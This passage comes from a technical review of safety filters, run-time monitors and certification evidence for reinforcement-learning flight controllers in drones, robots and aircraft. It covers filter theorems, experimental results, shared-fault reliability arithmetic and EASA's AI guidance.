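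Adding the penalty removed most of this dependence, but failures still rose from 1.0 to 7.3 per cent when Yang and colleagues removed the filter. The penalty alone also worked almost as well, and the difference of 0.8 percentage points over 1,000 environments could easily be chance. The filter helped more clearly during training, when it prevented collisions and sped up learning. Training with it also seemed to help when random disturbances affected the robot's motion. When tested with these disturbances and no filter, the combined method succeeded in 91.7 per cent of environments, compared with 87.6 per cent for the penalty alone.

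Yang and colleagues also prove a result about the filter in training. Its formula assumes continuous motion, but a simulator moves in small steps of length $\Delta t$. After $k$ steps, the margin satisfies

$$h_k \ge (1 - a\,\Delta t)^k\, h_0 - \frac{\mu(\Delta t)}{a\,\Delta t},$$

where $\mu$ measures the error from treating the margin as a straight line during each step. The last term shrinks to zero as the steps get shorter. For the drone, whose margin really is a straight line in height, it is zero anyway. With $a = 0.5$ and steps of 0.01 seconds, each step preserves at least 99.5 per cent of the margin. This guarantee applies only while the filter is running, so it doesn't cover the finished controller without it.

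The finished controllers also worked on a physical humanoid. With no filter, the robot steered around obstacles that its velocity command would have taken it into. It also climbed stairs with 0.3 m steps, where a robot trained without the method stumbled. These demonstrations are encouraging, but Yang and colleagues give no failure rate for them.

### A perfect filter costs nothing in the long run

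*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that an ideal filter does not hold the controller back if it stays in place.

Let $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ be the commands that are certain to keep the vehicle inside its safe set when it is in state $s$. A filter $\phi$ is perfect if, for every state in the safe set,

$$\phi(s,a) \in A_{\text{safe}}(s) \ \text{ for every command } a,$$

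$$\phi(s,a) = a \ \text{ whenever } a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s).$$

In other words, it blocks every unsafe command and never changes a safe one. Suppose that training finds a policy whose return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible with this filter. The theorem states that the policy and filter together then satisfy

$$V_{\text{policy + filter}}(s) \ge V^*_{\text{safe}}(s) - \varepsilon,$$

where $V$ is the long-run return and $V^*_{\text{safe}}$ is the best return that any safe policy could achieve. The vehicle also stays in its safe set throughout training, and an algorithm that is guaranteed to converge on ordinary problems of this kind will still converge with the filter.

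A perfect filter passes every command from the best safe policy unchanged, so that policy earns the same return with the filter as without it. The filter also makes every other policy safe, so none of them can earn more than the best safe policy. The best return with the filter therefore equals the best safe return.

The theorem assumes that the vehicle starts in its safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the vehicle's behaviour nor the reward changes over time. Damage in flight would break the last assumption. The theorem also requires that a perfect filter exist, which is a demanding condition. The barrier condition isn't perfect, because at 110 m it limits the drone's climb to 5 m/s, when the drone could climb at 7 m/s and still stop in time. Allowing for altimeter error also blocks some safe commands. If wind gusts of any strength are possible, however unlikely, no command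 is certain to be safe, so the designer has to assume a maximum gust strength.

This theorem is compatible with the results on dependence because it concerns the policy and filter as a pair and doesn't require the network's own proposals to be safe. If the best action is to climb as fast as safety allows, a network that always proposes 12 m/s could be optimal with the filter and exceed the ceiling without it. Yang and colleagues' filter-only controller, with its 98.8 and 38.7 per cent, shows both effects.

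Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a set of standard tasks for safe reinforcement learning. In one task the car had to reach a goal without hitting pillars or crossing the walls, and in the other it had to drive quickly around a circle inside the walls. They tried two filters, both with a learned fallback policy. One used a neural network to estimate whether a state was safe. The other simulated the proposed command followed by the fallback, and allowed the command only if the car could then come to a safe stop.

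Over five training runs per task, the simulation-based filter prevented every violation. The network-based filter let some through, but fewer than there were with either of two standard training methods. Controllers trained with the filters earned at least as much reward as the others. On the circle task, controllers trained with the simulation-based filter learned faster and reached a higher final score, probably because a car learning to drive fast without the filter often hits the walls.

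Neither filter was known to be perfect, so the experiments support the practical advice to train and fly with the same filter more than they test the theorem. A car can also recover more easily than an aeroplane because it can stop.

### Adding a filter to a finished controller

An engineer with a finished network might prefer to add the filter afterwards. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, tested this with four-legged robots that play against each other. In the symmetric game, each robot tries to reach the other's end of a 5.2 m long field. In the asymmetric game, one attacks and the other defends. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

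Wu and colleagues trained a filter against a simulated opponent that tried to make the robot fail. They then trained players with this filter and kept it on during the games. For comparison, they trained other players with four conventional methods and tested them with and without the same filter. The table includes two of these four methods.

| Training | Filter in games | Symmetric: won | Symmetric: safe | Asymmetric: won | Asymmetric: safe |
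|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the filter | Yes | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| Episode ends at a violation | No | 56.0% | 84.2% | 68.1% | 69.7% |
| Episode ends at a violation | Yes | 51.3% | 87.6% | 46.0% | 69.1% |
| Penalty for violations | No | 52.8% | 75.9% | 51.4% | 68.9% |
| Penalty for violations | Yes | 53.5% | 89.2% | 41.6% | 76.6% |

Adding the filter after training usually made the robots safer but barely improved their play. In the asymmetric game, one method's win rate fell by 22 percentage points and its robots became no safer. Wu and colleagues explain that the networks trained without the filter kept proposing unsafe commands, so the filter kept interrupting them. The networks trained with the filter had learned tactics that avoided unnecessary interruptions.

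Wu and colleagues also extend the perfect-filter theorem to games. If both players have perfect filters and have reached an equilibrium, neither can do better by switching to another safe policy. The theorem doesn't cover an opponent willing to play unsafely, which is closer to an intruder that ignores right of way. In the simulated symmetric game, though, even the strongest opponent, with or without a filter, had a win rate only 11 percentage points above its loss rate against their method, compared with 54 to 75 points against the conventional methods.

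Robots trained with the learned filter still broke a safety rule in about one symmetric game in ten. A physical robot also played against a human opponent, in ten trials as attacker and ten as defender. It achieved its aim in seven trials in each role, and avoided violations in eight as attacker and nine as defender. This was better overall than the alternatives, but the sample is small.

*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar benefit from training with the filter. Its simulated car scored 19.2 on the circle task with no violations. When the controller was trained without taking the filter's corrections into account, the score fell to 9.0 and 1.6 per cent of runs were unsafe. A new controller trained with the finished filter scored 18.5, again with no violations, so engineers may be able to reuse one filter for several controllers.

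Zhang and colleagues also simulated a humanoid walking near areas it had to avoid, such as the space around a person. The filter raised the share of safe runs from 80.4 to 99.95 per cent and kept 97 per cent of the original reward. About two of the 4,096 runs were still unsafe. When a strong push made it impossible to both stay upright and keep clear, the robot fell away from the protected area. The perfect-filter theorem doesn't apply to such cases, because it covers only states from which safety is still possible.

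However, this filter is itself a neural network, and Zhang and colleagues state that it has no formal guarantee. On an aircraft, it would put a second unverified network where run-time assurance requires a simple, trusted system.

Relying on the filter can be a problem even if it is never removed. In Hamilton and colleagues' two-dimensional docking test with the safe set defined in advance, controllers trained without a penalty for interventions triggered an average of 242 per attempt, compared with about one for those trained with the penalty. If each intervention carries even a small risk of failure, the controllers trained without the penalty face a much higher total risk, so the penalty is useful even when the filter stays.

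### When a controller never needs its monitor

The best result for a controller learning to stay within its limits comes from *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026). Its controllers choose both a command and how long to hold it, because updating less often saves computation and communication. During training, each override by the monitor carried a 100-point penalty. On a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables, the trained controller held each command for an average of 0.302 seconds, close to the maximum of 0.32, and never triggered the monitor. This remained true when the drone was 30 per cent heavier or lighter than expected.

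Haroon and colleagues describe this as a property of the controller in the conditions they tested and give no formal guarantee for other conditions. Their proof that the backup controller is stable doesn't apply to this quadrotor. With updates every 0.04 seconds, some errors could grow by 19 per cent per update instead of shrinking. The network performed well, but if it had made a mistake, the backup might not have saved the drone.

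A low override rate can rise sharply when conditions change. In a simpler task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, the monitor intervened on 0.04 per cent of steps in normal conditions and 13.9 per cent when the mass was reduced by 30 per cent. An engineer who had removed the monitor because of the first figure would have had no protection in the second case. Training with a wide range of masses eliminated this sensitivity with little downside, but engineers can only do that for changes they anticipate.

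Haroon and colleagues normally use 100 test episodes. Even if the monitor overrides the controller in none of them, the true override rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100 episodes (at 95 per cent confidence).

A monitor is not always necessary in training, either. When Haroon and colleagues replaced the override with an adjustable penalty on the 12-variable quadrotor, using SAC, the controller committed no violations and held its commands slightly longer. On the three simpler tasks, the same change led controllers to hold their commands for 21 to 52 per cent less time, with violation rates of up to 35 per cent. As in the docking experiments, the effect of the monitor varied with the task and the algorithm.

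### After the monitor hands back control

Little of this evidence comes from aircraft. The physical tests in the studies reported here all used walking robots. The only aircraft besides Haroon and colleagues' quadrotors was a simulated drone in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026), a study of what happens after a temporary override.

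The controller is a recurrent network, which carries a set of numbers from one step to the next as a memory. Even if its weights are frozen, this memory changes throughout the flight. It keeps updating during an override, while another system steers, so when the network regains control, its memory reflects manoeuvres the other system commanded.

The drone flew at 1.5 m/s through a 20 m square with ten other aircraft. It could detect at most three of them at a time, and could see its destination for only half a second in every 4.5 seconds. A network without memory reached the destination in about 10 per cent of flights, even with only three other aircraft.

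Conrad and colleagues simulated each flight twice from the same starting conditions, with and without an override. They excluded pairs with a collision during the override or within 1.5 seconds after the network regained control, to avoid attributing the overriding system's mistakes to the network. In 15 per cent of the remaining pairs, the standard network collided after the override but not in the uninterrupted flight. In 23 per cent, the override turned a successful mission into a failure.

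The standard network was overridden in up to half of its later training flights, so experience of overrides alone was not enough. Three redesigned networks also received a signal that another system had replaced their last command, along with the command they had proposed. This reduced the collision figure to between 4 and 6 per cent and mission failures to between 7 and 14 per cent, without worsening performance in uninterrupted flights.

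An override also moves the drone, which can cause trouble by itself. To separate the two effects, Conrad and colleagues copied the memory from an interrupted flight into a drone that was still on its original path. This raised the collision rate by 4.6 per cent, so the altered memory caused part of the harm. Erasing the memory at handback made matters worse, because it also removed useful information about the traffic.

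A single long override caused more failures than several short ones. One two-second override turned success into failure in 48 per cent of pairs, compared with about 30 per cent for four half-second overrides. Three one-second overrides did so in about 35 per cent, even though they lasted longer in total than the single two-second one.

Overrides meant to protect the drone could also end its mission. In one test, a monitor could take over when another aircraft came within 2 m, and it handed back control once every other aircraft was more than 3 m away. The standard network lost about 47 per cent of missions this way, and the redesigned ones lost 24 to 38 per cent. With a human operator intervening, the standard network lost about 65 per cent and the redesigned ones 21 to 25 per cent, based on 40 flights each.

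These figures come from a simplified two-dimensional simulation with one human operator, and Conrad and colleagues call for more training runs. But the problem could affect any controller with a memory. A latched monitor avoids chatter by keeping control for longer, which may leave the network less able to fly safely when it takes over again. The condition for handing back control therefore has to account for the network's memory as well as the aircraft's position and speed.

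## Faults, rule changes and running costs: what each approach leaves exposed

Training a network with its monitor can make overrides rare, but it doesn't help when the network and the monitor make the same mistake. If a learned controller attempts one violation per 1,000 flight hours and its monitor misses one attempt in 1,000, one violation gets through per million hours, provided the two failures are independent.

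Now suppose that 5 per cent of the attempts come from a fault that the controller and monitor share, such as an altimeter that reads too low or a rule that the engineers misread. The monitor misses all of these. If $r$ is the rate of attempts, $s$ the shared fraction and $m$ the fraction of other attempts that the monitor misses, the rate of violations is

$$r\,[s + (1-s)\,m] = 0.001 \times (0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.001) \approx 0.000051 \text{ per hour}.$$

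This is about 51 times the earlier rate. The table shows how much various changes would help.

| Shared faults | Controller attempts | Monitor misses (other faults) | Hours between violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 per 1,000 h | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 5% | 1 per 1,000 h | 1 in 1,000 | 19,600 |
| 5% | 1 per 1,000 h | 1 in 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| 5% | 1 per 1,000 h | 1 in 10 | 6,900 |
| 0.5% | 1 per 1,000 h | 1 in 1,000 | 167,000 |
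| 5% | 1 per 10,000 h | 1 in 1,000 | 196,000 |

Making the monitor a thousand times better adds less than 400 hours to the time between violations. Removing 90% of the shared faults, or training a controller that attempts a tenth as many violations, helps far more.

A proof has the same weakness. Suppose verification eliminated every violation caused by the network's weights and left only the 5 per cent caused by the altimeter or the misread rule. The drone would still exceed its ceiling about once every 20,000 hours, and a monitor that used the same altimeter and the same misread rule would not prevent these violations.

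These rates are only illustrative. According to *Machine Learning Applications in Unmanned Aviation*, by Schopferer, Donkels and colleagues, how to assess failure rates for machine-learning avionics is an open question.

### Failing together without a shared part

Two systems can fail together even if they have no parts in common. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain that some situations are harder than others, so a failure in one system makes it more likely that the situation is hard and that the other will fail too. Suppose one situation in 100 is hard, and that the controller and the monitor each fail independently in a tenth of the hard situations and never in the easy ones. Each fails once in 1,000 situations overall, but they fail together once in 10,000, which is 100 times as often as multiplying their overall failure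 rates would predict.

Littlewood and Rushby also give a reason to keep the monitor very simple, which is that engineers may then be able to argue that it probably has no design faults. The chance that both systems fail is at most the chance that the controller fails multiplied by the chance that the monitor has a design fault. These chances can be multiplied because whether the monitor has a fault doesn't depend on how hard the situation is.

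This argument leaves out hardware failures, and assessors can only estimate the two probabilities. A monitor built on a misread rule has a fault in this sense, so engineers need evidence that both the rule and the code are right.

Training can create shared faults too. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper about much more general AI systems, recommends using different techniques for monitoring and training, because the monitor is meant to catch what training missed. This recommendation is in tension with the evidence that supports using the same filter in training and in flight. If the filter fails to detect some rule violations that earn more reward, training can push the controller towards them. One solution is to keep the filter and add a separately built monitor that played no part in training.

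### Separate sensors and layered designs

Duplicated software is little use if every copy gets the same bad data. In October 2008, an Airbus A330 had an accident near Learmonth, Australia, because of a poor algorithm for removing spikes from angle-of-attack readings. Airbus flight controls use diverse software, but Littlewood and Rushby note that this algorithm had no diverse backup. Similarly, Hobbs and colleagues designed the safety filter for their learned wingman to be completely independent of the network, but it could still act on a wrong position report from the lead aircraft.

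Detect-and-avoid systems guard against this by comparing two sources. Many aircraft broadcast their own position over a radio system called ADS-B, which is precise but easy to fake. In *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility*, Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues report that DO-365 requires a drone to check these broadcasts against active surveillance, in which it interrogates the other aircraft's transponder. The two sources must agree to within a quarter of a nautical mile in range and 200 ft in altitude. The drone must repeat the check every ten seconds, and in that time two aircraft closing at 600 knots get 1.7 nautical miles nearer. It may manoeuvre automatically only to avoid aircraft whose broadcasts have passed the check.

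The range check is independent because the drone measures the range itself. The altitude check is much weaker because 14 CFR 91.217 requires an aircraft with both a transponder and ADS-B Out to report pressure altitude from the same source in each. If the aircraft's altimeter is wrong, both reports will give the same wrong altitude.

A monitor can also allow too large a difference between the values it compares. The monitor in *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS*, by Adolf, Faymonville and colleagues, compares how far a drone has moved according to its position readings with how far it should have moved at its measured speed. It reports a jump if the difference exceeds 1 m between readings. At 50 readings a second, a false position could drift by almost 50 m/s without setting off the alarm.

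Layers can also differ in how they respond. *On the Design and Optimization of an Autonomous Microgravity Enabling Aerial Robot* (2016) describes a drone with three nested zones. The drone normally stays in a cone around its planned path. If it leaves a larger critical zone, a separate system cuts power to the motors. The designers chose this zone so that a drone falling from anywhere inside it would land within the outer fence. The power cutoff doesn't need a working flight controller, though it will probably destroy the drone. It also relies on a correct position, so it should have its own receiver.

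### A temporary airspace closure

Suppose the authorities give an hour's notice that they are closing a circle of airspace for four hours so that helicopters can fight a fire. How quickly a drone can comply depends on where its engineers stored the rule.

| Where the rule is | What changes | What engineers must do again |
|---|---|---|
| Network's weights | The weights, by retraining | Tests and any proof |
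| Constraint layer | The permitted set | Check that the drone can always obey the new limits |
| Proof for a particular map | The specification | The proof, even if the network is unchanged |
| Monitor's data | The list of closed areas | Check that recoveries avoid the new area |
| Network's input | The input values | Nothing, if training and proof covered such closures |

Retraining is too slow for this closure. The HCAS Safety Net took 77 hours to train, and the closed-loop proof for VerticalCAS took 175 hours of processor time. A retrained network may also behave differently far from the closed area, so engineers can't limit their tests to the new rule.

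*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) shows how much testing a new controller can need. Before a learned controller pointed a small satellite in orbit, the team ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests on the flight processor and eight with other flight hardware. The processor tests revealed an error in how the software calculated commands, and showed that the controller was sending commands too often for the satellite to settle between them. Hobbs and colleagues write that concrete verification steps do not yet exist for controllers that are retrained periodically.

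Editing a monitor's data to close a circle of airspace could take minutes, but a drone already inside the circle would then be breaking the new rule. The monitor therefore needs an instruction for getting it out. If a recovery controller always returns the drone to its take-off point, and that point is now closed, the recovery will also break the rule.

A new kind of rule is also harder to add. A monitor with a list of closed areas can accept another area, but for a new right-of-way rule, such as the one proposed in Part 108, engineers would have to write and test new logic, and the drone might need another sensor.

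### Giving the network the rule as an input

Engineers can also train the network to take the current rule as an input. The two-unit network used earlier to illustrate a proof already works this way, because its input is the margin below the ceiling instead of the height. If a regulator lowers the ceiling from 120 m to 90 m, the software calculates the margin as $90 - z$, and the network and its proof need no changes. However, a drone already at 100 m would then have a margin of −10 m, which the proof does not cover. The network would command zero climb speed, leaving the drone 10 m above the new ceiling.

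A network that has the closure as an input can plan around it. Suppose the drone is 5 km from the centre of a closed circle of radius 2 km, and its destination is 5 km beyond the centre. It can steer for the edge of the circle immediately and arrive after 10.8 km. If it instead flies straight until a monitor stops it at the boundary, the trip is about 11.5 km, and other software has to plan the way round.

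Closures are harder to use as inputs than ceilings because they vary in number and shape. A network that receives only the distance and direction to the nearest closure could steer the drone into a dead end between two. More inputs would help, but training and any proof would then have to cover a larger range. Training still doesn't guarantee that the network will keep the drone out of closures, so the drone needs a constraint layer or monitor to enforce them.

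### Downloading the law

In 2014, the technology lawyer Eran Kahana proposed that vehicles download the laws that apply where they are. Stanford Law School's *Reining in the Drones* describes a drone that connects to a legal database before launch, checks that its rules are current and downloads any updates. In the air, it uses its position to apply local limits. Stadiums and film sets could also run electronic beacons that signal drones to stay away, much as a website's robots.txt file lists pages for search engines to skip.

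In Kahana's proposal, the drone would ignore orders that break the rules, and its operator could not change the settings. Kahana argues that this would protect operators and manufacturers from liability, and that operators rarely read the rules anyway. But 14 CFR 91.3 and Part 107 allow departures from the rules in an emergency, and this drone would take that power away from its operator.

An obvious weakness is that someone could tamper with the drone, the database or the messages between them. Kahana points out in later notes that a US copyright exemption allows owners to bypass software locks for repair and lawful modification, which could make these vehicles much easier to hack. A fake beacon could also close a street to a competitor's deliveries. Kahana also suggests that vehicles could add their own reports to the database, which would give an attacker another way in.

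Digital signatures would let a drone reject rules from an unknown source, but they can't detect a mistake in rules from the genuine source. An error of a tenth of a degree in latitude moves a closed area by 11 km. With a common database, the error would reach every drone at once. If the network, constraint layer and monitor all use the same download, none of them will detect it, which is the shared fault from the earlier calculation.

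A cautious design could accept new restrictions immediately but require a second source before lifting one. This would limit the harm from a false "all clear", though false restrictions could still ground the fleet. Each rule also needs a start and end time, and the drone needs instructions in case it loses its connection.

### Computing time on small processors

Checking every command takes very little time if the safe set is simple enough. *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance* (Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) timed networks and filters for a simulated spacecraft that inspects another. The networks had two hidden layers of 256 units, like the one on Boeing's Caravan. On a radiation-tolerant processor, the network took about 0.026 milliseconds and the filter about 0.12, with a worst case of 0.40. A drone climbing at 5 m/s rises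 2 mm in 0.40 milliseconds, so the monitor's computing time adds almost nothing to the 0.3-second response assumed earlier. Most of the filters tested took well under a second, but not all.

A filter that simulates a recovery before each command has more to calculate. Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022), in *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones*, write that the version with an optimization step typically needs a desktop-grade processor. They avoided this step by blending two commands:

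$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{des}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{rec}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta h}.$$

Here $u_{\text{des}}$ is the pilot's command, $u_{\text{rec}}$ is the recovery controller's, and $h$ is the smallest margin the drone would have during a simulated recovery. With $\beta = 0.5$ per metre, the recovery controller has less than 1 per cent of the control at a margin of 10 m, 37 per cent at 2 m and all of it at zero. On the real drone, $\beta$ also depended on the speed towards the boundary.

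This filter ran 400 times a second on a 10-gram microcontroller. Each run took about 0.35 milliseconds, so the filter used about 14 per cent of the processor's time. In one test, the pilot flew the drone towards a virtual wall at 104 km/h, and the filter stopped it 1.7 m short. Extra sensors are likely to weigh more than a computer this small.

Reducing the computation can also make the filter easier to approve. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (2025) points out that engineers who put an optimization program in the flight-control loop must certify it for every possible flight scenario. Researchers have since proposed several alternatives:

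- *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) replaces the program with two simple limits and some fixed matrix calculations. In an aircraft simulation, this filter enforced limits on roll rate, sideslip and sideways acceleration. The proof applies only to a simplified linear model.
- *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering* (2026) runs the program only when the safety margin is shrinking too far. A simulated spacecraft needed 142 runs instead of 2,401. The method assumes perfect knowledge of the spacecraft's state and a known limit on computing time.
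- *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2026) makes the amount of calculation predictable, but engineers still have to work out how long it takes on their own hardware.

### Fitting generated monitors to real aircraft

Writing the rules and connecting the monitor to the aircraft can take far more work than making the monitor fast. Adolf and colleagues spent about a year adding monitors to the German Aerospace Center's research drones. They wrote each rule as equations in a language called Lola, and software turned these into a monitor. They describe writing the specifications as "extremely difficult and expensive", though they found the benefits for testing and documentation immense.

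In ground tests, the monitors barely affected the flight computer, and the navigation, control and mission software all kept running at 50 Hz. But the monitors ran on the same computer as the flight controls, so a hardware failure could have stopped both. Schopferer and colleagues show an alternative, in which the monitor runs on its own programmable chip aboard a helicopter drone.

A later project fitted monitors to aircraft made by the German company Volocopter, including a cargo drone that can carry 200 kg. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of the monitors on flight records, in simulation, on the aircraft's hardware and in flight. The specification could stay the same in all four settings, but each setting supplied data in a different form and needed its own connection to the monitor. The team built a software layer to translate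 the data so that the monitor didn't have to change.

Not every monitor reached a flight test, and those that did informed the ground station without taking control. The project therefore provides much more evidence about what it takes to connect a monitor than to let it take control. Baumeister and colleagues present automatic responses as a next step.

Automatically generated monitors still need careful review. Torens and colleagues print a specification that should limit a bearing error to 0.8 degrees at long range, but as printed, it triggers the alarm when the error is within the limit and not when the error exceeds it. One line of the generated code also calculates something different from the formula in the comment above it. These may be mistakes only in the printed examples, but a real monitor with the first mistake would miss the bearing errors it was meant to catch. The comments,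 which link each piece of code to its formula, would help a reviewer find the second.

### Recovery controllers and false interventions

The recovery controller can be the hardest part to build. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, flew a blending filter on a modified F-16 in September 2024. They used a level 180-degree turn as the recovery manoeuvre and tuned it using extensive simulations and pilots' comments. Over five flights and 14 tests, the filter kept the aircraft within its altitude limits and out of closed airspace, even when the pilot tried to break the rules.

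The flights also revealed problems that a proof about a simplified aircraft would not show. The filter intervened relatively far from the altitude floor. When the pilot kept pushing against a limit, the aircraft oscillated up and down as control shifted between pilot and filter. It also exceeded its g-limit by fractions of a g because its controls responded in a more complicated way than modeled. Giving the recovery controller more authority would reduce the oscillation but leave the pilot with less.

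False interventions add to the running costs. Suppose a monitor checks the aircraft 50 times a second and wrongly intervenes on one check in a million. If the errors are independent, it will interrupt the flight about every 5.6 hours. If the controller attempts one violation per 1,000 hours, the monitor will make about 180 false interventions for each necessary one. Each intervention also relies on the recovery controller, which can fail.

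Guerin, Ferreira and Delmas (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, measure this trade-off with three quantities: the hazard a monitor removes, the hazard that remains, and the performance lost to its interventions. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies them to a vision-based landing system with two monitors, one for conditions outside the operational design domain and one for images unlike the training data. Together, the monitors reduced the hazard score from 0.202 to 0.127, with an availability loss of 0.275. The scores depend on how the evaluators weigh hazards and lost performance, so they are not failure rates.

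Combining different types of monitor removed nearly as much hazard as adding up what each removed separately, which supports layered designs. But a third monitor, meant to detect when the network was likely to be wrong, added almost nothing on deliberately corrupted images to the monitor that looked for unfamiliar images. Whether another layer is worth its false alarms therefore depends on which faults the aircraft encounters.

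Even an accurate warning may not justify a takeover. The satellite tested by Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues had a monitor that predicted when its controller would stop pointing at the target. In one test in orbit, the prediction began to worsen about 350 seconds before the satellite broke its pointing requirement. But the controller was correctly turning the satellite away to keep its sensor clear of the Sun. A monitor that took over at the first warning and restored the original aim could have pointed the sensor too close to the Sun.

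Some systems don't need a separate recovery controller. Torens and colleagues suggest that when a detect-and-avoid system can't confirm another aircraft's position, the monitor could restrict the kinds of alert or manoeuvre the system may recommend. This takes much less work than building a second controller, and it works when a pilot can see the traffic and take over. A drone that flies itself still needs a safe command to follow when the monitor rejects the network's command.

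## What aviation regulators accept as evidence

An operator can't put a learned controller into service until an aviation authority approves it, so the choice between embedded rules, proofs and monitors also depends on what evidence the authority will accept. As of early December 2026, neither Europe nor the United States has a finished standard for certifying these controllers. The existing guidance mainly covers lower-risk networks that learned from labelled examples and don't change after training. Boeing's Caravan controller doesn't fit that description, because it learned by trial and error and a mistake could cause a collision.

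### Trusting the network or trusting the monitor

Engineers can argue that the network itself is trustworthy, or they can treat it as untrusted and argue that a monitor will contain it. Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, write the argument for trusting the network in roughly this form:

$$C \land V \ \therefore\ P.$$

Here $C$ means that engineers have verified the necessary properties of the controller, $V$ means the same for the vehicle, and $P$ is the conclusion that the aircraft is safe and airworthy. With a monitor, the argument becomes

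$$C' \land R \land V' \ \therefore\ P,$$

where $R$ covers the monitor, and $C'$ and $V'$ are sets of properties that should be easier to verify. The symbol ∴ means "therefore", but this step is a judgement that the evidence is sufficient, not a mathematical deduction.

For the drone with a 120 m ceiling, $C$ would include proof that the network never commands a climb above that ceiling. $C'$ might require only that the network sends its commands in the right format and at the right rate, but the engineers must also show that the monitor receives the correct height, acts early enough and always has a working recovery.

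### Why testing is not enough

Authorities demand more evidence when a failure would do more harm. Aviation standards express this as an assurance level, from A for the most critical functions to D for functions whose failure would have minor effects. The table shows the usual limits on equipment failure rates in airliners, and how many hours of testing without a failure would demonstrate each rate at 95 per cent confidence.

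| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Highest rate per flight hour | Test hours without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |

A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take about 340 years to complete the tests for level A. Authorities don't apply these rates directly to software, because a design error is not a random failure. Instead, they require more rigorous development at the higher levels, but it is difficult to decide what that means for a network. Christensen and colleagues cite work that fitted a few networks, including one that classifies runway signs, into conventional assurance processes up to level C, but they write that standard methods are insufficient above that level.

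### Europe's learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has the more detailed method for assuring the network itself. Issue 02 of its concept paper on artificial intelligence, published in March 2024, covers machine learning that assists people (Level 1) or works with them under their oversight (Level 2). These levels describe how much authority the system has and are separate from assurance levels A to D. EASA calls the document a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. It can still apply the document to an individual project through a Certification Review Item, which records how the applicant will deal with a new issue.

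The main idea is learning assurance, which means planned work to find and correct errors in the learning process. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes objectives for data management (DM) and for the learning process and trained model (LM).

| Objectives | What the applicant must show |
|---|---|
| DM-07, DM-08 | The data meet defined standards, for example for completeness, accuracy and labelling |
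| LM-02, LM-05 | The network meets suitable performance measures on independent data |
| LM-03 | The training hardware and software are identified, and qualified if the applicant relies on them as evidence |
| LM-04 | A numerical bound limits how much worse the network could do on new inputs |
| LM-06 | Converting the network for the flight computer does not degrade its behaviour |

A mathematical proof could help meet several of these objectives, but not all of them. Engineers who prove that a network never commands a climb faster than 5 m/s must still show that it does its job well and that the version on the flight computer behaves like the one they analysed. Christensen and colleagues argue that a Safety Net simplifies this work because its stored corrections guarantee agreement with the table at every grid point.

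EASA's initial limits exclude many of the controllers that most need such evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only networks trained offline on labelled examples, with no parts at assurance level A or B. EASA also will not lower a network's assurance level just because the network is a small part of a larger system. The first applications are likely to be modest. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois names systems that warn pilots of a runway overrun, followed by traffic detection.

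### Europe's next proposals

On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first proposal to turn this guidance into rules. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), the proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. The public comment period closed in March, and EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

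EASA has also started work on the more autonomous systems that the first proposal leaves out. In June 2026, it released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation (Level 3), in which the human user may be remote or absent. The draft therefore covers the Caravan's training method but doesn't approve it. Guidance on reinforcement learning also doesn't automatically permit learning in flight, because engineers can train a controller by trial and error and freeze it before take-off, as Boeing did.

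*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, explains that Proposed Issue 03 covers hybrid AI, which combines machine learning with symbolic AI. Symbolic AI here means a program that draws its own inferences from a store of knowledge, not a conventional program with every rule written into its code. By that definition, a network with a simple ceiling monitor is not hybrid AI, and engineers could develop the monitor as ordinary software.

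The essay describes two ways to oversee a Level 3 system. Under remote oversight, a person intervenes when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" replaces the watchful human. This resembles run-time assurance, but a human overseer does more than check a list of limits. A monitor that enforces a ceiling would not detect that the drone was circling pointlessly or flying towards a thunderstorm. If engineers use another learned system to detect such problems, they will have to assure that system as well.

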